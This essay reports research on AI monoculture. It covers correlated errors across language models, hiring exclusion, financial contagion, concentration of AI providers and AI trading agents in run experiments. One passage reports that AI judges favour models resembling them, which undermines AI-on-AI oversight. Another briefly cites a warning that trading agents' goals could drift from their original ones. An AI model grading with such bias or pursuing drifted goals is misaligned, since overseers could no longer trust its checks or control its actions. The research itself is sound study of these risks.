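The usual worry about monoculture is that a shared algorithm will fail everyone when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also do harm in ordinary conditions. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

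Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. The human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, where each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, a firm's hire has these average values:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
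|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms adopt it, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 each would get if neither did. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. With a shared ranking, that firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would judge the candidates afresh and might favour someone the algorithm had underrated.

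Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of accuracy among the human evaluators, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. The proof assumes that a fresh opinion is worth having, in the sense just described, and that a firm does better when its rival chooses less well. The loss in the example is only about half a percent, and not every shared algorithm is harmful. One that put the best candidate first 64% of the time would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

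### How often models choose the same wrong answer

If each firm used a different model, the problem would disappear only if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on over 350 models, mostly using the models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

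When two AI models both answered a question wrong on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most questions had nine wrong options. Agreement there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

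Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They used a different measure, which compares how often two models' results match with how often they would match by chance, given each model's accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy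 match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance ((91 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.5). The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

This similarity matters when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Meta Llama model that was more accurate.

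A panel of AI judges helps less than its size suggests because the judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges was 0.39, which makes the variance of the average vote about 4.1 times what it would be if the judges were independent. The nine votes therefore carried roughly as much information as 9/4.1, or 2.2, independent ones. A majority vote can also do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

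### Hard questions or shared faults?

All these comparisons depend on a null model, the baseline for how often independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual baselines don't account for some questions being harder than others. The criticism comes from within the field, since Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues and Manish Raghavan helped develop the original theory.

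Suppose two unrelated models each get 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each difficulty level. If half the questions are easy, each model is right 75% of the time overall. A baseline that uses only this overall figure predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions. They will both be wrong on 10.25%, nearly always on hard questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would therefore report a correlation of about 0.2 between the errors of two unrelated models.

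Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each question a number *d*, which is higher for easier questions, and a number *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(*a*θ + *d*), where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Any correlation that remains after allowing for these chances counts as excess. The models looked strongly correlated when the researchers allowed only for ability, but the excess shrank substantially when they added difficulty, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

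That seems to show that earlier studies had mistaken hard questions for shared faults, but a second experiment suggests otherwise. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation between them almost vanished, even though these models probably share much of their design and training data. It appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies.

The same pattern appeared in a controlled test with 57 small models that predicted people's incomes. Forty were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. The forests looked independent when the researchers analysed only that group, but their similarity became visible when the analysis included other types of model.

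This method has the most trouble detecting monoculture when the models are all alike. Nobody can observe a question's difficulty directly, so the method infers it from how many models fail. If ten near-copies all miss a question because of a gap in their shared training data, the method treats the question as very hard and doesn't attribute the shared failure to their similarity. If a different kind of model answered the question easily, that would show the problem was with the ten models.

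The models on the HELM leaderboard may be failing independently on hard questions, or they may share faults that go undetected because the leaderboard includes no sufficiently different model. More questions of the same kind would not settle which, because both explanations fit the same table of right and wrong answers. A richer null model would not settle it either, because Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement without any dependence between the AI models.

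The result was clearer in the Hugging Face data, which cover a more varied set of models. The models formed two clusters that mostly matched who had built them and how, and did not match their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture among these models.

Besides question difficulty, a simple baseline can miss models' tendency to choose certain answer positions, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out. If each of two models, when wrong, chooses option A half the time and two other options a quarter of the time each, their wrong answers will match 37.5% of the time by chance, rather than the 33% expected if they chose evenly. With a baseline that allowed for such tendencies, the excess of shared errors between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model was not statistically significant, although the comparison used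 only 12 questions that both got wrong.

The right null model depends on the question. Testing whether common training methods have made models alike requires accounting for how hard each case is. But for a patient whose tumour ten diagnostic systems all miss, the raw rate of joint failure is what matters, however hard the scan was to read. Choosing a remedy requires both measures, since a different model helps only if the case is hard for the existing models in particular. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose null models on theoretical grounds, compare several, and investigate any differences in the results.

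### Tests of recent frontier models

The latest models in the hiring test by Kim and colleagues came out in 2024. Chen has since tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most capable available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI systems predicted only 2.3%. Figures for pairs also underestimated joint failure in the example of the ten firms. With so few joint failures in Chen's test, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

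Question format also made a large difference. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. Chen then put 79 of these questions to the models without the answer options, and every model failed the same 10 (12.7%). When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests, which supply most of the evidence on correlated errors, can therefore hide joint failures that would occur in ordinary use. However, a question with a faulty answer key would also count as a joint failure.

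Chen's results could mean that the models share faults, or only that they find the same problems hard. Evidence from other recent models is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agree on wrong statements more often than chance predicts. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best performers, a Claude and a Gemini model, were almost unrelated across 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. If that result held more widely, it would contradict the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Developers have released stronger models since June 2026, so even Chen's figures may not describe the current frontier.

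People share misconceptions too, so judging whether AI makes society more fragile also requires comparing it with the people it replaces. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research put the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is large, but a fair comparison would give both groups the same questions. A surprising event makes nearly all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with many surprises would raise the correlation for people as well.

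### Exclusion in hiring

A person whom one employer rejects by mistake can apply to another, but this helps little if both employers' systems make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms decided independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom good human recruiters would also have rejected.

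In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested both the concern that different models make the same mistakes and the opposite concern, that equally accurate models treat the same person so differently that decisions become arbitrary. The results for 50 language models fell between the two. The models resembled one another, but differences in the prompt, the instructions a model receives, produced some variety. Two employers that use the same model with different instructions may therefore not always reject the same people.

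The best real-world data come from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications from 2018 to 2022. The company's algorithms, which were not language models, rejected an average of 41.8% of applications. If ten positions each rejected applicants at that rate independently, about 0.02% of people would be rejected by all ten. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all of them. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so different employers were judging the same performance.

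To see what happens without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm closely matched what independent decisions would produce. As with question difficulty, differences among applicants weaken this comparison. Real applicants differ in how well they suit most jobs, so even independent employers would often reject the same people. The researchers had made their applications about equally appealing, which removed most of that effect. The pymetrics data therefore show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering is due to the shared vendor.

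Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But to get the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions of the kind that similar people applied for, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though the number of algorithms affects which ten. If the firms share an algorithm, the first firm's second choice is likely to be the next firm's first choice, because the top candidate has already been hired. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier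 to find and correct, because outcomes follow directly from one ranking.

They take more seriously the objection that a variety of algorithms pools more information and is more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. They reply that one system could combine many algorithms and keep these benefits, but they are unsure whether that is practical.

Kim and colleagues found some support for the argument about jobs. They simulated a market in which each firm had one vacancy. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. But the argument depends on a fixed number of places. Banks can approve more or fewer loans, and a shared error in a medical test can harm every patient it affects without benefiting anyone else. Even where the number of jobs is fixed, a single algorithm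 may leave the same people out year after year.

### The value of a second provider

How much a second provider helps depends on how many mistakes its model shares with the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared errors is

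p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each misjudge 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong on 13% of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%, while lowering both error rates to 20% instead reduces it to below 10%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly. A buyer who wants a second opinion may gain more from an accurate model than from one made by a different company.

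Models can also share security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimated that groups of models trained on the same teacher shared more weaknesses than the groups they came from. Safety tests of one model at a time can miss this. In a small experiment with image classifiers, the overlap grew although the individual models became hardly any easier to attack.

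*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far developers can avoid shared errors when all their models learn from the same data. When errors come from chance in the training process, running it several times can, under some conditions, produce models that seldom all fail on the same case. Repeating the training does not help if the errors come from a gap in the data. For example, if one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career history, a training set of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. Every model trained on a set without them may reject the group's members. With 5,000 applicants, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

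## Do failures spread from one organisation to the next, or strike many at once?

Ten companies that rely on the same faulty AI model can fail together without affecting one another. But each may also have customers, lenders or partners that depend on it, and some of those may then fail too. Economists have studied this combination most thoroughly in banking, where firms owe one another money and where the crisis of 2007–08 severely tested their theories.

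### A loss passing along a chain of banks

Suppose bank A owes 100 to bank B, B owes 100 to bank C, and C owes 100 to an outside investor. Each bank also has depositors, who have first claim on its money. Each bank has capital of 8, meaning its assets are worth 8 more than its debts.

If A loses 20 on its other business, its capital absorbs 8 and A pays B 12 less than it owes. B's capital absorbs 8 of that, so B pays C 4 less than it owes. C's capital covers the 4, so C survives and pays the investor in full, although A and B have failed.

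If all three banks lose 20 at once, all three fail. Each would fail even with no debts between them, so contagion causes none of the failures. The debts only change who bears the losses. B loses 12 from A on top of its own 20, and falls 24 short. C falls 36 short, and the investor bears all of that shortfall. Without the debts between banks, each bank would leave its own outside creditors 12 short, for the same total of 36.

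Working from A to C is easy because no other bank owes A anything. If C owed money to A, each bank's payment would depend on all the others. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this problem with what economists call a clearing model. In a version that puts depositors first, each bank pays

p = min(d, c − x + r),

where d is what it owes, c is the value of its other assets after it has paid its depositors, x is its loss, and r is what it receives from other banks. If c − x + r is negative, the bank pays nothing. A bank with several creditors pays them in proportion to what it owes each of them.

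The calculation of payments starts by assuming that every bank pays in full. It then reduces the payments of banks that cannot, and repeats. Payments only fall, so they settle at values that are consistent with one another. Eisenberg and Noe proved that such a set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

### Why a dense network can be robust yet fragile

When only A lost money, its debt to B bankrupted B, but it also let the capital of B and C absorb a loss that A's creditors would otherwise have borne. More links therefore give a failure more ways to spread, but they also divide the loss among more organisations.

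*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) simulated this trade-off with 1,000 banks and random debts between them. Each bank had lent 20% of its assets to other banks, in equal amounts, and had capital worth 4% of its assets. A bank that failed repaid nothing. A bank with four borrowers had lent 5% of its assets to each, so a single failure bankrupted it. A bank with six borrowers had lent 3.3% to each, so it could survive one failure but not two. This is a threshold rule like the one in Watts's model of cascades, and here too large cascades are possible only when the average number of links per bank is within a certain range.

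Gai and Kapadia simulated the failure of one randomly chosen bank and counted it as contagion if more than 5% of all banks failed. When banks had three or four borrowers on average, contagion occurred in up to about 80% of simulations. When they had more than eight, it occurred in at most five simulations out of 1,000, but in those cases every bank failed. With so many links, one failure seldom bankrupts another bank, but if it does, the survivors soon have several failed borrowers at once. In a later version of the paper, Gai and Kapadia (2010) concluded that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 had been a poor guide to its future.

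The assumption that failed banks repay nothing makes contagion much more likely. In the chain of three banks, B would lose 100 instead of 12, and C would fail too. Gai and Kapadia defend the assumption by arguing that lenders may assume the worst during a crisis, because nobody knows how much creditors will recover, or when. When they allowed partial repayment, contagion became less likely but the overall pattern stayed the same.

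The size of the first loss also matters. Suppose a bank falls 50 short on its debts, and every lender has capital of 8. If ten lenders share the loss equally, each loses 5 and they all survive. If there are only five lenders, each loses 10 and they all fail. But if the shortfall is 100, ten lenders lose 10 each and all fail, whereas with five lenders, only those five fail and the other five banks lose nothing. Having fewer lenders then protects the rest of the banking system, but outside creditors bear 60 of the loss instead of 20.

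*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2013) proved a general version of this result for banks with equal total debts and claims. As long as losses are small and few, the safest network has every bank borrowing equally from all the others, and the most fragile is a ring in which each bank has a single lender. Once losses pass a threshold, the dense network becomes fragile, and a network divided into clusters of banks, with few ties between clusters, is safer. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had conjectured in 2009 that highly connected financial systems were "robust-yet-fragile" in this way.

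Both models show that a system can go a long time without cascades even though one larger shock could bring it down. Neither shows how often such a shock occurs, or how its damage compares with what the same banks would suffer if they were not connected.

### How much debts between banks add to the damage

Glasserman and Young (2013) compared these two possibilities for banks in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* They call contagion "weak" if one bank is less likely to make a group of others fail than all of them are to fail from separate losses of their own. They proved that, for a wide range of loss distributions, contagion is weak whenever every bank has the same amount of assets outside the banking system, whatever the pattern of debts between banks.

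Glasserman and Young's later survey, *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2016), explains why with an example. A mortgage company with assets of 100 and capital of 5 has borrowed from an investment bank that also has capital of 5. The mortgage company goes bankrupt if it loses more than 5, but it takes a loss of more than 10 to bankrupt the bank too. If the chance of losing more than 5 is 1%, then under the distributions they use, the chance of losing more than 10 is below 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

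Two banks that each have a 1% chance of failing from their own losses will both fail one time in 10,000 if those losses are independent. But banks often hold similar loans. If one bank's failure meant that the other had a 20% chance of failing for the same reason, both would fail one time in 500. A common cause would then be at least 20 times as likely as contagion to bring both down, provided that contagion does so no more than one time in 10,000.

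Glasserman and Young also put a limit on the total damage. If every bank owes a share β of its debts to other banks, each euro that a bank fails to pay leaves other banks up to β euros short, and they may in turn leave others β² short. The total shortfall, including the original euro, is at most 1/(1 − β), the same formula that gives the average size of an outbreak when R is below 1. For the large European banks in a 2011 stress test, the highest estimate of β was 0.43, which gives a multiplier of about 1.75. If no bank has more than a 1% chance of defaulting, debts between banks add at most 1.75% to the system's expected losses. Even if every euro of shortfall destroyed another 50 cents in bankruptcy costs, the limit would be only 4.2%.

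These limits are much less reassuring in a crisis. If every bank had a 20% chance of default, debts between banks could add as much as 35% to expected losses under the same formula. An expected loss also averages over good and bad years, so it can look small even if it includes a rare collapse of the whole system. Contagion also need not be weak when banks differ greatly in size. Its most dangerous source is a large bank with little capital that owes much of its debt to other financial firms.

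Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model has no outside creditors with first claim on a bank's money, which limits the losses that can reach other banks. In the chain of three banks, depositors had first claim and lost nothing, so the lending bank bore the whole shortfall. Glasserman and Young reply that banks and ordinary customers both own deposits and bank debt, so it is unrealistic to rank claims by who holds them. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about which contracts are typical.

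### What the 2008 crisis supports

Bankruptcy records mostly support the claim that debts alone seldom cause a cascade. Helwege and Zhang (2014), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, studied American financial firms that failed or came close to failing between 1980 and 2010. One bankruptcy rarely set off a series of others, because creditors usually had too little at stake for the loss to wipe out their capital, even when several of their borrowers failed at once.

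Helwege and Zhang also found that when a firm failed, its creditors' share prices fell, and so did those of its rivals, especially rivals in the same area or line of business. Neither effect was exceptionally large. The fall in rivals' shares may reflect a common cause, although it looks like contagion. If one mortgage lender fails, investors learn something about the loans that similar lenders already hold.

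This record has a gap, because governments tend to rescue the firms whose failure they fear most. The insurer AIG had sold several large banks guarantees against losses on mortgages and other assets. In 2008 it could not meet its obligations, and the US government paid them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rescue, and opinions differ. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded that AIG's collapse could have brought down its counterparties and caused cascading losses, as Glasserman and Young report. The legal scholar Hal Scott uses AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers to argue that people overstated how interconnected the system was, according to a Cato Institute review of his book *Connectedness and Contagion*.

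AIG's trouble also began before most of the losses it had insured occurred. As mortgages deteriorated, AIG became more likely to have to pay out on its guarantees, so the banks demanded collateral, and those demands brought AIG down. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that only about a third of the losses from borrowers' worsening credit in the crisis came from actual defaults. The rest came from falls in the market value of claims on firms that had not defaulted.

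Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 caused some direct losses. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that investors used almost like a bank account, held Lehman debt and had to close. But investors then withdrew money from other money-market funds, including some with no exposure to Lehman. Money-market funds had been a major source of short-term loans to companies, and lenders generally began to hoard cash. Glasserman and Young conclude that the following days looked more like a run on funding than a cascade of defaults. The run eased only after the US Treasury guaranteed the funds' assets.

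Losses can also spread through prices. Suppose two banks owe each other nothing but each hold 100 of the same bond and have capital of 8. If one has to sell in a hurry and the price drops by 10%, the other loses 10 and fails. Economists call this kind of forced sale a fire sale. Duarte and Eisenbach (2021), in *Fire‐Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, built an index of how vulnerable the American financial system was to fire sales. It started to rise quickly in 2004, earlier than most other measures of systemic risk, and had tripled by 2008. They built the index after the crisis, so it did not predict it.

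The evidence from 2008 points to both a common cause and contagion. Many institutions had made similar bets on American mortgages, and their losses then spread mainly through falling prices and frightened lenders. A complete map of who owed money to whom would have left out much of that spread. It would not have linked Lehman to the money-market funds that held none of its debt, or two banks whose only connection was owning the same bond.

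### When many firms share a technology supplier

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that disabled millions of Windows computers worldwide. Each computer received the fault directly from CrowdStrike and none passed it to another, though they failed so close together that it could have looked like a very fast epidemic. The reproduction number R between the machines was therefore zero, as it is between people who all catch bird flu from poultry. Failures spread from one organisation to another only where those with disabled computers could no longer serve others that depended on them.

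Sending the update to a small share of customers first would probably have revealed the fault before it reached the rest, whereas cutting the affected computers off from one another would not have helped. A staged release like this is only possible when one company controls the common cause.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system. They contrast a chain, in which losses pass from one institution to the next, with a hub that many institutions depend on directly. When a hub is in trouble, so are all the institutions that depend on it, even if they have no dealings with one another. They use the CrowdStrike failure, which they misdate to 2025, as an example of what can happen when a critical service has very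 few suppliers.

AI services look more like a hub. Cecchetti and colleagues note that thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a handful of providers, because such models are expensive to develop. If many institutions rely on one model, a flaw or a corrupt update could make them all fail at the same moment. Regulators' traditional stress tests of debts between banks would not capture this well, because the banks may owe each other nothing. Models from different providers also sometimes give the same wrong answers, so institutions could share a fault without sharing a provider.

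The authorities have since repeated the warning. On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the global financial system, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Bailey thought advanced AI might substantially change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. He warned that this could undermine confidence across whole markets, especially because financial firms depend on "highly concentrated third-party service providers". An attack on a shared provider would be a common cause of failures, and the loss of confidence could then spread to firms that the attack had not touched, as it did after Lehman.

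In November 2026 the European Central Bank published research that reached a similar conclusion about AI models and cloud computing, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. The researchers note that banks can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. A bank can also be exposed through its loans to companies whose business is being changed by AI.

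These warnings are plausible, since suppliers are concentrated and CrowdStrike showed how one supplier's mistake can reach millions of machines. But they do not measure how large the harm is likely to be. The available figures mostly concern adoption. Roughly one EU company in five was using some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points from 2024, according to Eurostat figures that EconoTimes reports. Cecchetti and colleagues report that the share in 2024 ranged from more than 25% of companies in Denmark and Sweden to less than 4% in Greece, Hungary and Poland. These figures do not show which provider each firm relies on or what would stop without it. The ECB's researchers warn that surveys are hard to compare because they use different definitions and questions, and they call for better data on how firms use AI.

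### What a map of firms and suppliers can show

A map of suppliers can reveal dependence that no single customer would notice. Five banks might buy AI tools from five different companies, four of which rent their computing from the same cloud provider. The banks' lists of suppliers would not overlap, but a map that included the suppliers' own suppliers would show that a single outage at the cloud provider could affect four of the five banks.

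A map can also help to distinguish contagion from a common cause after the event. Suppose an AI provider goes down at midnight and comes back at 8 pm. Firm A stops working at 8 am and firm B at 4 pm, while firm C keeps going throughout. This could be a chain in which only A uses the provider, B depends on A, C depends on B, and each can run for 8 hours without its supplier. The outages would then shrink from 20 hours at the provider to 12 at A and 4 at B, which is too short to stop C. The losses in the chain of banks also fell from 20 to 12 to 4.

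All three firms might instead use the provider directly and be able to manage without it for 8, 16 and 24 hours respectively. They would stop and restart at exactly the same times as in the first case, so telling the two cases apart takes other evidence, such as a map of who buys from whom. The difference matters to B, which needs a substitute for A in the first case and for the AI provider in the second.

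A map of links leaves out those 8 hours, although they determine how far an outage spreads. They protect a firm roughly as capital protects a bank. A firm that uses an AI model to draft advertisements looks the same on the map as one that uses it to approve payments, but the first could probably do without the model for weeks. How long a firm can cope also depends on whether a substitute provider has room for new customers. If every customer of a failed provider turns to the same rival at once, the rival may be unable to serve them all.

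Recovery time matters just as much. The example assumed that each firm restarts as soon as its supplier returns. If each instead needs another 5 hours to restart, A is down for 17 hours, B for 14, C for 11 and a fourth firm for 8, so the same 20-hour outage stops four firms instead of two. If restarting took longer than the 8 hours that each firm can manage alone, outages would grow longer at every step. After the CrowdStrike update, technicians had to fix every disabled computer by hand, so an organisation's recovery depended on how many technicians it had as well as on how quickly CrowdStrike corrected the fault. In the letter, Bailey likewise urged the financial sector to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them.

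Counting links is also an unreliable way to find the most dangerous firm. Glasserman and Young found no compelling evidence that the usual measures of a bank's position in a network predict financial instability. One reason, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, is that standard centrality measures can pick out the wrong bank when banks fail only after their losses pass a threshold. AI services probably have thresholds too, since a short outage may do no harm to a firm that a longer one would stop.

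A map may still reduce contagion if people can see it. Before Lehman failed, officials could not find out who would lose money or how much. Glasserman and Young argue that such uncertainty can cause runs that would not happen if everyone knew who owed what. Similarly, if a widely used AI model had a serious flaw and customers could not tell which banks relied on the model, they might withdraw money from banks that had never used it.

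## Do AI traders act alike under stress?

Fire sales are most dangerous when many investors sell at once. In June 2026, Breeden warned that AI agents could create this danger by reacting alike, and that it would be greater if the agents' goals had drifted from the original ones. So far, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though Breeden thinks this could change quickly.

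Other kinds of automated trading are already common. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets. But firms have given language models little freedom to trade, so most evidence on how these models would trade on their own comes from artificial markets.

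### Runs on a sound fund

In the working paper behind that article, *Ex Machina* (2025), Anand and colleagues had AI agents play a game about an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to withdraw their money now or stay. Withdrawing pays 1. To pay each investor who leaves, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the loss. If W others leave, an investor who stays receives

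2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments.

If θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody else leaves, so everyone should leave. If θ is above about 0.76, staying pays more than 1 even if the other 29 all leave, so everyone should stay. Between these values, the best choice depends on what others do. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if all 29 do. An investor who expects more than 20 others to leave should therefore leave too, as in a bank run.

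Some of the agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, and trained for 500,000 rounds. At first they behaved sensibly, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default by making θ the probability that the fund's investments succeeded. Investors who stayed got nothing if the investments failed. The average payoff was the same as before, but the Q-learners now withdrew when θ was below roughly 0.85, even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

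The explanation is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Each agent keeps an estimate of what staying is worth. After a round in which it stays, its new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain payoff from leaving. The chance of five defaults in any given five rounds is one in 3,125, but over many thousands of rounds it is almost bound to happen. The agent then leaves, so it no longer sees how often staying pays. It still tries random actions, but less often as training goes on, so it may never correct the mistake. Each departure also makes staying less profitable for the others.

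A further test supports this explanation. When a failed fund still paid 0.75, with the average payoff unchanged, the Q-learners no longer ran from funds in which staying was always better. Slower learning only delayed the run. Agents that never stopped experimenting would estimate the value of staying more accurately, but Anand and colleagues consider constant experimenting unrealistic because it is costly.

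The other agents were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model, each of which read a description of the game and decided once. The risk of default hardly affected them, because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from bad experiences. They all left weak funds and stayed in strong ones, but they split on funds in the middle range, even though they were copies of the same model with the same instructions. Their written reasoning shows that they worked out almost perfectly how many others would have to leave before staying became a bad choice, but they had no basis for guessing how many would leave. Some assumed everyone would choose what was best for the group, and stayed. Others assumed the rest would play safe, or planned for the worst, and left.

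The copies' reasoning became much more uniform when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of the true value. Each copy could infer that the others' readings were similar to its own. They all settled on leaving if their reading fell below a cutoff, which in theory is about 0.57. This makes the outcome more predictable but not necessarily safer. If the readings are very accurate, nearly every copy leaves a fund whose θ is 0.55, although it would have paid them 1.10 each if they had all stayed.

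Anand and colleagues measured how the agents behaved, but they chose the payoffs and tested only one language model, released in 2025. They also never put Q-learners and language models in the same fund. Fewer language-model agents withdrew when the prompt described the same choice without mentioning funds or investors.

### Following the crowd

Traders can also act alike by copying one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time. Traders act in turn and see all earlier trades. A market maker, who buys from and sells to all of them, adjusts the price after each trade. A trader herds by ignoring the private signal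 and doing what most earlier traders did.

In one version of the experiment, the price already reflects everything that earlier trades reveal, so herding is never profitable. In the other, the market maker doubts that there is any news and adjusts the price too slowly, so following earlier buyers can be profitable. The professionals followed their own signals in 46% of decisions in the first version and 51% in the second. Four language models averaged 61% and 97%, according to Hansen and Lee's June 2026 presentation. The individual models ranged from 37% to 98% in the first version.

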